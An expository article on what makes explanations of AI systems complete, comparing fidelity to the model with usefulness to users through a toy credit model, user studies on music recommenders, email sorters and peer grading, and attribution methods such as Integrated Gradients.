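# Complete explanations of AI systems: fidelity to the model and usefulness to the user

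## What it means for an explanation to be complete

An explanation of an AI system is information about why the system produces its outputs. Explainable AI is the research field that builds and tests such explanations, and it exists largely because many widely used models are too big to understand by reading them. Some people in the field call an explanation complete if it captures everything in the model that bears on the output, while others call it complete if it gives the person who receives it enough for their purpose.

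Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications and refuses an applicant because of the model's output. The bank could give her every number in the model, every operation it performs, and the data it learned from. Or it could tell her, "You have three open loans. If you had repaid one of them, we would have approved your application." *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) allows that the full specification might count as a complete explanation, but adds that no human recipient could comprehend it. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the scale of real models with ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs some ten billion operations on a single image. At 5,000 numbers to a page, the parameters alone would fill 10,000 pages. The two-sentence explanation leaves out nearly all of this detail,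 but it gives the applicant something to act on.

### Models and kinds of explanation

A model, in this sense, is a rule that turns an input (the applicant's details) into an output (approve or refuse). Training sets the numbers inside the rule, which are its parameters. A toy credit model is small enough to check by hand:

score = 4 + income − 2 × open loans − missed payments

Income is in tens of thousands, and the bank approves anyone who scores zero or more. The applicant earns 30,000, has three open loans and has missed two payments. Her score is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, so the bank refuses her.

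A local explanation covers one output, such as a refusal, and a global explanation covers the whole model. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) adds a middle level, the cohort, for explanations that hold for a subgroup of cases.

Some models, such as the toy formula, are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. For larger models, researchers usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. LIME, a well-known post-hoc method, makes many small variations of one input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula serves as an approximation of the model near that input. Many post-hoc methods, including LIME, produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output.

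The bank's two-sentence letter is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Such explanations are almost never unique. In the toy model, repaying one loan would have raised the applicant's score to 1, while earning 10,000 more or missing one fewer payment would have raised it to 0. A letter could truthfully name any of these changes, but they aren't equally useful to her because she can repay a loan and cannot undo a missed payment. Sokol and Flach make the same point about a refusal that cites the applicant's age.

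### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

Explanation fidelity is how well an explanation describes the model it explains. Researchers who study language models usually call this "faithfulness". Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide fidelity into soundness and completeness, terms they take from Kulesza and colleagues' study of a music recommender. Soundness is the degree to which an explanation's claims about the model are true. Model-centred completeness is the degree to which an explanation covers everything in the model that affects the output.

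Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, compare soundness and completeness to precision and recall, the standard scores for a search. Precision is the share of results that are right, and recall is the share of all the right results that the search found. Suppose the bank's letter lists the applicant's loans, missed payments and age as the reasons for the decision. The toy model doesn't use age, so two of the three stated factors are correct and soundness is two thirds. The model has three inputs and the letter names two of them, so completeness is also two thirds. Removing age from the letter would make soundness perfect but leave completeness unchanged.

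Completeness and fidelity are rarely easy to separate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, finds that some treat completeness as one part of fidelity, while others define fidelity as capturing all the information in the model. The review also finds the two hard to evaluate separately, because an omission can mislead as badly as a falsehood. For example, a rejection letter that mentioned only the applicant's income would contain no false statement, since more income would have helped, but it would still mislead her about why her application was rejected.

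A shortcut for assessing a stand-in model, such as LIME's formula or a short list of rules, is to run it and the original on the same inputs and measure their output agreement, the share of outputs that match. Sokol and Flach suggest comparisons of this sort as a measure of soundness. For example, a stand-in that refuses everyone with three or more loans, and gives the same answer as the bank's model for 90 applicants in 100, has an output agreement of 90%.

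### What "complete" can mean on the model's side

Even with the user left out altogether, researchers apply at least four different tests of completeness. The applicant's refusal gives an example of each.

| The explanation is complete if… | Example from the toy model |
| --- | --- |
| it covers every part of the system | The letter explains income, loans, missed payments, the constant 4, and how they combine into a score |
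| its contributions add up to the output | Compared with a typical applicant who scores 6, she loses 1 for income, 4 for loans and 2 for missed payments, which accounts for her −1 |
| it is enough to reproduce the output | The letter gives the formula and the cut-off of zero |
| it holds beyond the single case | "With three loans and two missed payments, we refuse anyone earning 30,000 or less" |

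*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives the strictest version of the coverage test. It treats a model as a graph of connected parts, and a complete explanation must cover both every part (structural coverage) and every required combination of parts (compositional coverage). Someone who knows what each of the bank's three inputs means, but not that the model adds them up, has only structural coverage.

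The second test, on contributions, is called the completeness axiom in work on feature attribution. The third is the definition that Markus and colleagues adopt, which requires an explanation to contain enough information to compute the output for a given input. The fourth comes from Sokol and Flach, who propose measuring how far an explanation generalises by dividing the number of cases it applies to by the number of all cases. If the rule in the last row of the table applies to 8 applicants in 100, its completeness by this measure is 8%, however accurate it is for those eight.

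An explanation can pass one test of completeness and fail another. The contributions −1, −4 and −2 add up exactly, but they don't show what would happen if the applicant repaid a loan. The −4 for two extra loans could come from a model that subtracts 2 for each, or from one that subtracts nothing for the second loan and 4 for the third. Telling these models apart requires the formula. So readers learn little from the claim that a method gives complete explanations unless they know which test it refers to.

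Explanation scope, the set of questions about a model that an explanation can answer, is useful to consider alongside all four tests. The bank's counterfactual letter shows what the applicant might have done differently, but not whether the bank would treat a man with the same record the same way.

### What "complete" can mean on the user's side

User-centred completeness is the degree to which an explanation gives a particular person what they need for a particular purpose. The two-sentence letter may be all that the applicant wants, but it is nearly worthless to an auditor who has to check the model for age discrimination. Markus and colleagues argue that the reason for wanting an explanation should determine how much weight each of its properties gets. A clinician who wants to check that a diagnostic model relies on sensible features has different needs from a researcher who hopes to learn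 something new from it.

One of two broad ways to find out whether an explanation meets someone's needs is to ask them. Perceived completeness is a user's rating of whether an explanation leaves out anything important, and subjective usefulness is their rating of how much it helps them. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) used ratings in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* to evaluate explanations of a fake-review detector. They first interviewed ten people about how they judge product reviews, then had a language model write explanations based on those habits of judgement. In a second study, 166 participants compared these explanations with the usual display, which highlights the words that weighed most with the detector. Participants rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.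 Because these are ratings, including one of persuasiveness, the result shows which explanations people prefer but not which describe the detector better.

An explanation has demonstrated usefulness if tests show that it helps users do something better, such as make decisions or predict the model's output. Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict that output. Hase and Bansal (2020) describe two versions of the test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, the user sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual version to language models, comparing feature attributions put into words with reasons the models write themselves.

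Simulatability is close to Markus and colleagues' definition of completeness, but it depends on what a person can actually predict from the explanation, not on what could in principle be computed from it. A computer could predict every decision from the bank's printout, but the applicant would probably predict them no better with it than without it.

Earlier tests had made the task too easy. LIME's output, for instance, includes the predicted probability, so a user who sees a LIME explanation of a test item can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test items. They also balanced the test items between cases the model got right and wrong, so that users couldn't succeed by working out the true answer themselves. Their 32 undergraduates studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the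 same 16 examples with explanations attached and repeated the predictions. Any improvement in the second round counted as the effect of the explanations.

Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped users, each in one setting. LIME raised accuracy on a table of personal data by about 11 percentage points, from an average baseline of 71%. A method that compares each input with a stored typical case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from 63%. Both results deserve some caution, because with twenty comparisons in the two main sets of results, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The study could also easily have missed smaller gains, since the margins of error were mostly around nine points or more. Users' ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them. They rated a composite of several methods among the best, but it produced no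 clear improvement.

Other experiments have found the same gap between ratings and performance. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations with no explanation and with placebic ones, which have the form of a reason but carry no useful information. The actionable explanations significantly improved performance, but ratings did not differ significantly. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the group with actionable explanations made the smallest errors and improved the most with practice, while satisfaction with the practice round did not differ significantly between groups. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people found the explanations equally good. The same study tested whether ratings of explanatory power were equivalent for the two kinds of explanation, and could not establish that they were. Still, both experiments suggest that a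 survey alone would have missed the difference in performance. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, attribute part of the mismatch to explanations that leave people falsely believing they understand a system. Ratings and performance can still be related. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust and modestly with task accuracy.

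Tests of performance can go wrong too. Because human studies are expensive, some researchers now let a language model play the part of the user. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these simulated users depend very little on the explanations. On several datasets the simulated user scored above 0.7 when it had only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. Half the test items were errors by the model under study, so a simulated user that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, it had to predict at least 40% of the model's wrong answers without an explanation. Replacing the names with neutral labels such as "Class 1" removed that shortcut, but the best score then went to a dummy explanation that only revealed which label stood for which name. A high simulatability score is therefore evidence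 for an explanation only if the same user does clearly worse without it and the explanation hasn't leaked the answer.

### Why the two sides pull apart

Gilpin and colleagues describe a conflict between interpretability and completeness. They define interpretability as describing a system simply enough for a person to understand, and completeness as describing its operation accurately. An explanation is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This definition of completeness is broader than those above, and Markus and colleagues point out that it amounts to fidelity as a whole. It would make the printout a perfectly complete explanation of any neural network, and one that is always available. But the printout is hard to read, as accurate descriptions tend to be, and descriptions that are easy to read tend to predict little.

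Gilpin and colleagues propose that a method should offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and that researchers should judge it by the whole curve from the most readable description to the most complete, instead of by a single explanation. This is practical for stand-in models such as LIME's, because researchers can count the terms in the formula and measure how closely it follows the original model as terms are removed. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse if someone has tuned the description to hide undesirable features of the system. They warn that evaluating explanations only by human ratings makes this more likely, because people tend to prefer simpler descriptions and researchers may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

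Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews more than 250 publications on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event, and instead select one or two causes from very many. He cites a story, a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car accident. Its causal diagram has over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant, but people who explain the accident mention only a few.

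In Miller's account, a contrast guides the choice of which causes to cite. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected, and a good answer cites the difference between the two cases. His example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture as a beetle would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. To explain why it chose "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs rather than eight. An explainer can give a complete answer of this kind without listing, or even knowing, all the causes.

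This fits the refused loan, but the applicant needs a more specific comparison than "Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?" That question contrasts the refusal only with its absence, and Miller relays an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that such a contrast brings back the demand for all the causes. Suppose the bank approved her last year, when she had the same income, the same missed payments and one loan fewer. Then "you have taken out a third loan" is a complete answer to why it refused her this time but not last year. In practice, people often leave the comparison unspoken, so the bank would have to guess it.

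Gilpin and colleagues and Miller both recommend something shorter than the printout, but for different reasons, which affects what counts as a good compromise. Gilpin and colleagues treat brevity as a concession to limited readers, so every omission is a loss. For Miller, most omissions do no harm, because the omitted material answers questions that nobody asked. Miller has strong evidence about what people ask for and prefer, but weaker evidence about whether they are right to. In one study he reviews, participants had to explain a woman's weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and they preferred one cause (pregnancy) to three separate ones. When later experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo supplied figures on how common the conditions were, the preference for a single cause weakened but persisted, even in cases where several causes together were more probable. A preference for simplicity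 can therefore lead people to the wrong explanation. Nearly all of this work also concerns everyday explanations of events, which is a different task from auditing a credit model.

The two accounts conflict outright over persuasion. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to win trust, whereas Gilpin and colleagues object to simplified descriptions whose limits users cannot see.

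### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, and researchers on language models now use this distinction for the problem. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, while a plausible one convinces people. An explanation can be either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the plausible but unfaithful kind may be the most dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

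Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. Their thought experiment is a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the system when it is right and do better at their task. Yet every explanation is false, because the highlights had nothing to do with the answer. The case is artificial, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit, but it shows that explanations can help users without being faithful at all. They conclude that nobody should use human ratings or users' performance to measure faithfulness.

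Purely computational measures that treat output agreement as evidence of faithfulness assume that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as one of three assumptions behind existing tests, and leave its validity for later discussion. They also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so the two will diverge on some input. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, and working out when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change from one task or model to the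 next.

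## A music recommender explained in four ways

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examines how an explanation's soundness and completeness each affect the person reading it. The researchers built a working music recommender, wrote four sets of explanations that differed in soundness and completeness, and measured how well listeners came to understand the program. They also asked listeners whether the explanations were accurate and whether they left anything out, so the completeness the researchers set can be compared with the completeness users perceived.

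### How the recommender chose songs

The recommender chose artists first and songs second. Each participant named five artists they would like to hear on a playlist. The program compared this list with the habits of about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm and found the 15 whose favourite artists overlapped with it most. It then picked 20 other artists that these 15 "nearest neighbours" often played and collected the 25 most popular songs by each, which gave 500 candidate songs.

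The program used decision trees to choose among the candidates. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a song (is it louder than a certain level, is its tempo within a certain range) that ends in "like" or "dislike". A single tree fits chance patterns in the songs it was trained on, so the program trained 100 trees on different random samples and combined their votes, a technique known as bagging. The training examples for "like" were the 1,500 songs that the neighbours played most, and those for "dislike" were 1,500 favourites of listeners who shared no artists with the neighbours. If 93 of the 100 trees voted "like", the program gave the song a certainty of 93%. The eight songs with the highest certainty went on the playlist.

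### Four sets of explanations

Participants received a paper sheet titled "Why this song?" that gave the reasons for each recommendation. Kulesza and colleagues lowered the sheet's soundness by describing a simpler model than the real one. The most sound version showed a sample of four of the recommender's 100 trees. For the medium version, the researchers trained a single tree to imitate the votes of the 100 and presented that tree as the reason. For the least sound version, they did the same with a decision stump, a tree that uses only one feature, so loudness might be the only reason given for a recommendation. The recommender itself stayed the same, although Miller describes the experiment as simplifying it.

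Completeness depended mostly on the other sheets. Every participant received a full list of the song features the program could use, and a sheet that traced the choice of artist to some of the neighbours. The more complete sets showed more neighbours and included the program's level of certainty. The most complete sets also had a flow chart of the process, from the participant's five artists to the finished playlist.

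| Group | Reasons given for the song | Neighbours shown | Certainty | Flow chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound and complete | Four of the 100 real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One imitation tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Four of the 100 real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. Kulesza and colleagues randomly assigned five to the medium group and four to each of the other groups. After each song on their playlists, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had recommended it. Participants then completed a questionnaire. The researchers scored each person's mental model, meaning their internal picture of how the program worked, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of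 correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

### What participants learned

The group given sound and complete explanations had three of the top four scores, including the highest, 8.4. The complete but unsound group had the second-highest average. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, and the sound but incomplete group was also among the worst. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium set to be the best compromise.

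The two groups given highly complete explanations named more of the features the program used, an average of 5.5 per person compared with 4.3 in the other groups. They also named fewer features it did not use, 4.6 compared with 6.3. The differences are modest, and even the better groups named nearly as many wrong features as right ones.

Some additions helped more than others. Half of the participants who consulted the flow chart later described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet, though few people consulted it. The certainty figure made the explanations more complete by the researchers' definition, but only two participants mentioned it, once each. So completeness seems to have helped when it supplied a missing piece of the process, not simply because it added information.

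Participants who saw the real trees found them hard to understand. They made an average of 7.0 remarks that expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail, compared with 3.3 in the other groups. They also looked at the song sheet for more songs than the complete but unsound group did (7.6 compared with 6.3) and went back to earlier sheets more often. One woman said she was looking for features that recurred across songs.

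Kulesza and colleagues suspect that these sheets distracted participants from the rest of the explanation. As evidence, they report that participants with high soundness viewed the flow chart 0.8 times on average, against 1.4 times for those with low soundness. This comparison is doubtful because the sound but incomplete group never received a flow chart. If the 0.8 average includes that group, the high-soundness participants who did have the chart viewed it an average of about 1.6 times, more often than those with low soundness.

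### Users did not rate soundness and completeness separately

At the end, participants rated on a 21-point scale whether the explanations were accurate about why the program chose each song, and whether they included all the important information. If people could perceive the two properties separately, the group given sound but incomplete explanations should have rated accuracy higher, and the group given complete but unsound ones should have rated completeness higher. But each person's two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average, and both groups rated their explanations slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness.

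The complete but unsound group had the flow chart, the certainty figure and all 15 neighbours, but they noticed that something was wrong and rated their explanations as incomplete. One participant, whose sheets kept giving loudness as the reason, couldn't understand why the program went back to it and didn't use energy "or like, anything else". When Kulesza and colleagues added the two ratings together as a measure of trust, this group had the three lowest scores. The stump gave a single cause, which is close to the short answers that Miller finds people prefer, but it didn't satisfy people who could see that it was implausible.

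Kulesza and colleagues treat the low completeness ratings as a mistake, which is right by their own measure because it mostly counts the kinds of information supplied. But a stump that names one feature leaves out the others that influenced the trees' votes. If completeness means covering everything that bears on the output, the participant who complained about loudness had found a real omission. By that definition, the sheet was incomplete as well as unsound, because it presented the stump as the program's reasoning while leaving out most of that reasoning. Some of the overlap in the ratings may therefore come from the explanations themselves rather than from participants confusing soundness with completeness.

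Participants did make clear mistakes about completeness elsewhere. All 17 had the complete list of the program's inputs, but each assumed at some point that it used other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant had read the list several times before she asked whether the program considered lyrics. She read it again and concluded, "Oh right, so probably not then." A list of inputs is only complete to a reader who understands that it leaves nothing out, and people can easily assume that the program considers whatever matters to them in a song. Credit applicants in a 2026 experiment also read more into their explanations than was there.

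Participants rated how often the explanations included every important detail, from 0 ("never") to 21 ("always"). The average answer was 13.0, and in the sound and complete group it was 18.0. Explanations that were complete by the researchers' definition thus received the highest ratings only when they were also sound.

More recent evidence also suggests that people's ratings of an explanation mostly reflect one general opinion. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, collected ratings from 167 people on 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants answered five questions about each explanation, including whether it was plausible, understandable and sufficiently detailed. A single factor accounted for 74.1% of the variation in their answers. The accuracy question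 was about the model's prediction rather than the explanation, so the study doesn't directly repeat the music study's comparison. Still, it suggests that asking whether an explanation is sufficiently detailed mostly measures whether people like it.

Liedeker and colleagues also computed a completeness score for each explanation. They took the five features that most influenced the prediction and calculated what share of their combined influence came from features the counterfactual changed. Across all explanations, this score had almost no correlation with people's combined ratings (less than 0.1 in either direction). It correlated with several of the ratings for obesity but with none for heart disease. With only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, so weaker ones may exist. However, the score would need a large correlation with people's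 ratings to replace them.

### Does completeness matter more than soundness?

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness is more important than soundness. They base this on participants' understanding scores and on whether participants thought the explanations were worth the effort. To measure the latter, they took ratings of how well participants felt their time was spent and subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The complete but unsound group had the highest net score, more than three times that of the medium group or the sound but incomplete group. The sound and complete group came second. The researchers therefore advise designers to give up some soundness and keep the completeness if users find full explanations too much work.

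The evidence for this ranking is weak because only two comparisons between groups change one property and hold the other fixed. The sound and complete group differed from the complete but unsound group only in soundness, and from the sound but incomplete group only in completeness. That group understood the program better than either of the other two. It is safer to conclude that both properties helped, at least for this recommender.

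Ranking completeness above soundness requires comparing the two losses, which have no common unit. The researchers reduced soundness by replacing 100 trees with a single question, and completeness by removing the flow chart, the certainty figure and ten neighbours. A milder or harsher cut to either could have reversed the order. Each group in this comparison had only four people, so one unusually attentive participant could also have made a large difference. Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative, and its numbers are more useful for choosing what to test next than for settling which property matters more.

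The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of soundness from that of completeness. Everyone with low soundness had the flow chart and all 15 neighbours, while half of those with high soundness had no flow chart and only five neighbours. As soundness increased, fewer participants understood how the program chose artists, but the difference in completeness may entirely explain this.

The scoring suggests that soundness helped more than the main conclusion implies. Participants lost points for saying that the program followed a single path through a decision tree. The medium group's sheet showed only one tree, so a participant in that group could lose points by believing the explanation. This may be part of why the group did so badly. A stand-in can closely match the real model's outputs and still teach people something false about how that model works.

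Trust is another reason to hesitate over the advice to give up soundness. The group given complete but unsound explanations found them the most worthwhile but trusted them the least. Such explanations may be enough for a listener who wants a rough idea of how the program chose the artists, but someone trying to correct its choice of songs would be working from a false description of the program.

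### An email sorter that users could correct

Two years later, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming the user. In explanatory debugging, a program shows the reasons for its predictions and the user corrects those reasons directly. Kulesza and colleagues now argue for explanations "as sound as practically possible", because participants in the earlier study had distrusted the least sound ones and people tend to ignore explanations they don't trust.

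They applied the principles in EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders, one for hockey and one for baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For two folders, the calculation comes down to this:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (the ratio for each word in the message, multiplied together)

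A word's ratio is its probability in hockey messages divided by its probability in baseball messages, and a word that occurs twice counts twice. Suppose the folders are the same size and a new message contains "Stanley", which is four times as likely in hockey messages, and "player", which is equally likely in both. The odds are 1 × 4 × 1, or four to one, so the program is 80% certain the message is about hockey. If the hockey folder had half as many messages as the baseball folder, the odds would fall to two to one and the certainty to about 67%.

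EluciDebug displayed each part of this calculation. The further a word's ratio was from even, the larger the word appeared. A bar chart compared the folder sizes, and a final line showed how the two parts combined to give the program's certainty. A separate panel listed every word the program could use, with bars that users could drag to make a word count for more or less. Users could also add or remove words and undo any change.

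An ordinary text classifier may use thousands of words, and a panel that listed them all would be useless. Kulesza and colleagues point out that showing only the most important words makes the explanation less complete, so they reduced the model instead. They decided that a user should have to look at no more than 50 words, then found in tests that accuracy was no better with 50 than with the 10 most informative. EluciDebug therefore started with 10 words, which made a complete explanation short enough to read.

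The researchers tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by labelling messages. The program began with five labelled messages on each sport, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Afterwards, the researchers asked them how the program would classify 12 short messages and why, and graded only the reasons.

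| | Full version | Version without explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding, total (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Obvious words (out of 8) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Words with no obvious link to the topic (out of 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Effect of folder size (out of 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy of the resulting program (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Users of the full version understood the program better and benefited more from each correction. They also rated it more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 on a six-point scale), so their opinion of its usefulness agreed with the measured benefits. The study found no sign that they felt more burdened.

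About three quarters of the gain in understanding came from words with no obvious link to the topic. Part of the gain may be due to how the test was run, because users of the full version had a sheet in front of them listing the important words. Their scores reflect what people can do with such an explanation in hand more than what they remember without it. Although EluciDebug gave folder size its own chart in every explanation, most people in both groups failed to give it as the reason for even one message.

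The study can't show how much completeness contributed, because the full version added sound explanations, complete explanations and a new way to correct the program together. A model small enough to explain completely may also be less accurate for someone with plenty of labelled data. When the researchers retrained the programs on every word in the messages that participants had labelled, the group without explanations had an F1 of 0.94, against 0.87 for the group with them. The group without explanations had labelled almost four times as many messages.

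### When more detail makes things worse

Reading an explanation takes time and attention, and participants in both studies by Kulesza and colleagues had plenty of both to give. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the drawbacks of detail with 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack. Some saw maps of which objects most affected the program's estimates, some saw bars showing the points it predicted for each choice, some saw both, and some saw neither. Before each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the program would do, so the study tested simulatability as well as understanding.

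At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the program significantly better than people who had seen neither. Seeing only one kind didn't produce a significant improvement. But people who had seen both were not consistently better at predicting the program's decisions, and at three of the 14 decisions they did worst of all the groups while people with no explanation did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations answered correctly by assuming the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both kinds tried to weigh everything they had seen. Chance alone would produce this ordering of the groups about once in 14 decisions, so three is suggestive but not strong evidence. The timing data are clearer. Seeing both explanations slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from each kind alone, and people in this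 group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

More detail can also reduce trust. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) describes a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The instructor's promise of a statistical adjustment reassured the students, but they were upset again when they saw their original and adjusted marks. Kizilcec tested for the same pattern in an online course where learners graded each other's essays and an algorithm corrected for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. He randomly assigned 103 learners to receive one of three messages. The shortest gave the grade and said it came from their peers. The medium message also explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted for bias and accuracy. The longest added the individual peer grades and showed how the adjustment had changed them.

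Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Learners had also graded their own essays, and he counted them as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

| Message | Disappointed learners | Other learners |
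| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, trust was highest with the medium message and lowest with the longest. Those who saw the longest message also felt they understood the grading less than those who saw the medium one, so "more complete" can be misleading here. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused them, or drew their attention away from a fair procedure and back to a grade they didn't like. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

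The result is tentative, partly because the groups are small. The table divides 103 people into six groups, averaging about 17 each. The effect of the message differed significantly between disappointed and other learners, but Kizilcec reports no direct test of the medium message against the longest. The medium message closed the gap in trust partly because the other learners trusted the system less with it than with the grade alone. Every outcome is a rating, so the study doesn't show whether learners who saw the longest message knew less about how the grading worked.

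Trust was highest with the most detail in Kulesza and colleagues' music study but not in Kizilcec's experiment, probably largely because the studies gave different kinds of detail. In both, a description of the overall process seems to have helped. The individual peer grades hurt trust in Kizilcec's experiment. They added little information about the method but may have reminded learners how some of their peers had judged their work, whereas participants in the music study saw no criticism of their own work.

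The music participants spent up to two hours with the explanations while a researcher asked them questions, whereas the learners read a message on a web page. The learners' grades counted towards a certificate, and the message gave them no way to change the result. When the researcher asked the music participants whether the effort was worthwhile, the researcher raised the possibility of improving the recommendations. People may be more willing to work through a long explanation if they can use it afterwards.

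Users' expectations also matter, so an average effect of detail is hard to interpret. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that making an emotion-detection system more transparent led some users to think it more accurate and others to think it less accurate. In Kizilcec's experiment, too, the message had no significant effect on trust across all learners combined.

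*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared short and detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. Detailed explanations increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. The study was small, with 32 people who each saw one of four explanations of a property recommender, according to the project page *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026). It also tested progressive disclosure, which reveals the information in steps. Kulesza and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2013, with concrete reasons first and the abstract overview on demand. In the 2026 study, progressive disclosure made people feel that they learned more, but it did not effectively reduce the mental effort.

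## Feature attributions that add up to the output

In the studies above, researchers decided how much detail an explanation should contain and then asked or tested people. For feature attributions, the completeness axiom requires the attributions to sum to the model's output minus its output on a baseline input, and anyone who can run the model can check this by arithmetic. The refused applicant's attributions (−1 for income, −4 for loans and −2 for missed payments) satisfy the axiom when the typical applicant is the baseline.

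Those figures are easy to calculate because the toy model is linear. Each feature has a fixed weight, and its attribution is that weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. A neural network has no such fixed weight for each feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are two of the most common attribution methods for neural networks, and both satisfy the axiom.

### Integrated Gradients

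*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input can miss a feature's effect entirely. In the paper's example, a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit even though it accounts for the whole output.

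Integrated Gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input:

1. Choose a baseline x′, such as a black image for an image classifier.
2. Move from the baseline to the actual input x in a straight line, changing all the features together in small, equal steps.
3. At each step, compute the gradient for every feature.
4. Average each feature's gradients and multiply the average by the feature's total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

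As the steps get smaller, the average becomes an integral:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model and α is the fraction of the distance covered. The attributions add up because a gradient times a small step is a small change in the output, and these changes sum to the whole difference in output between baseline and input. This holds for any sufficiently smooth model. In practice, Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

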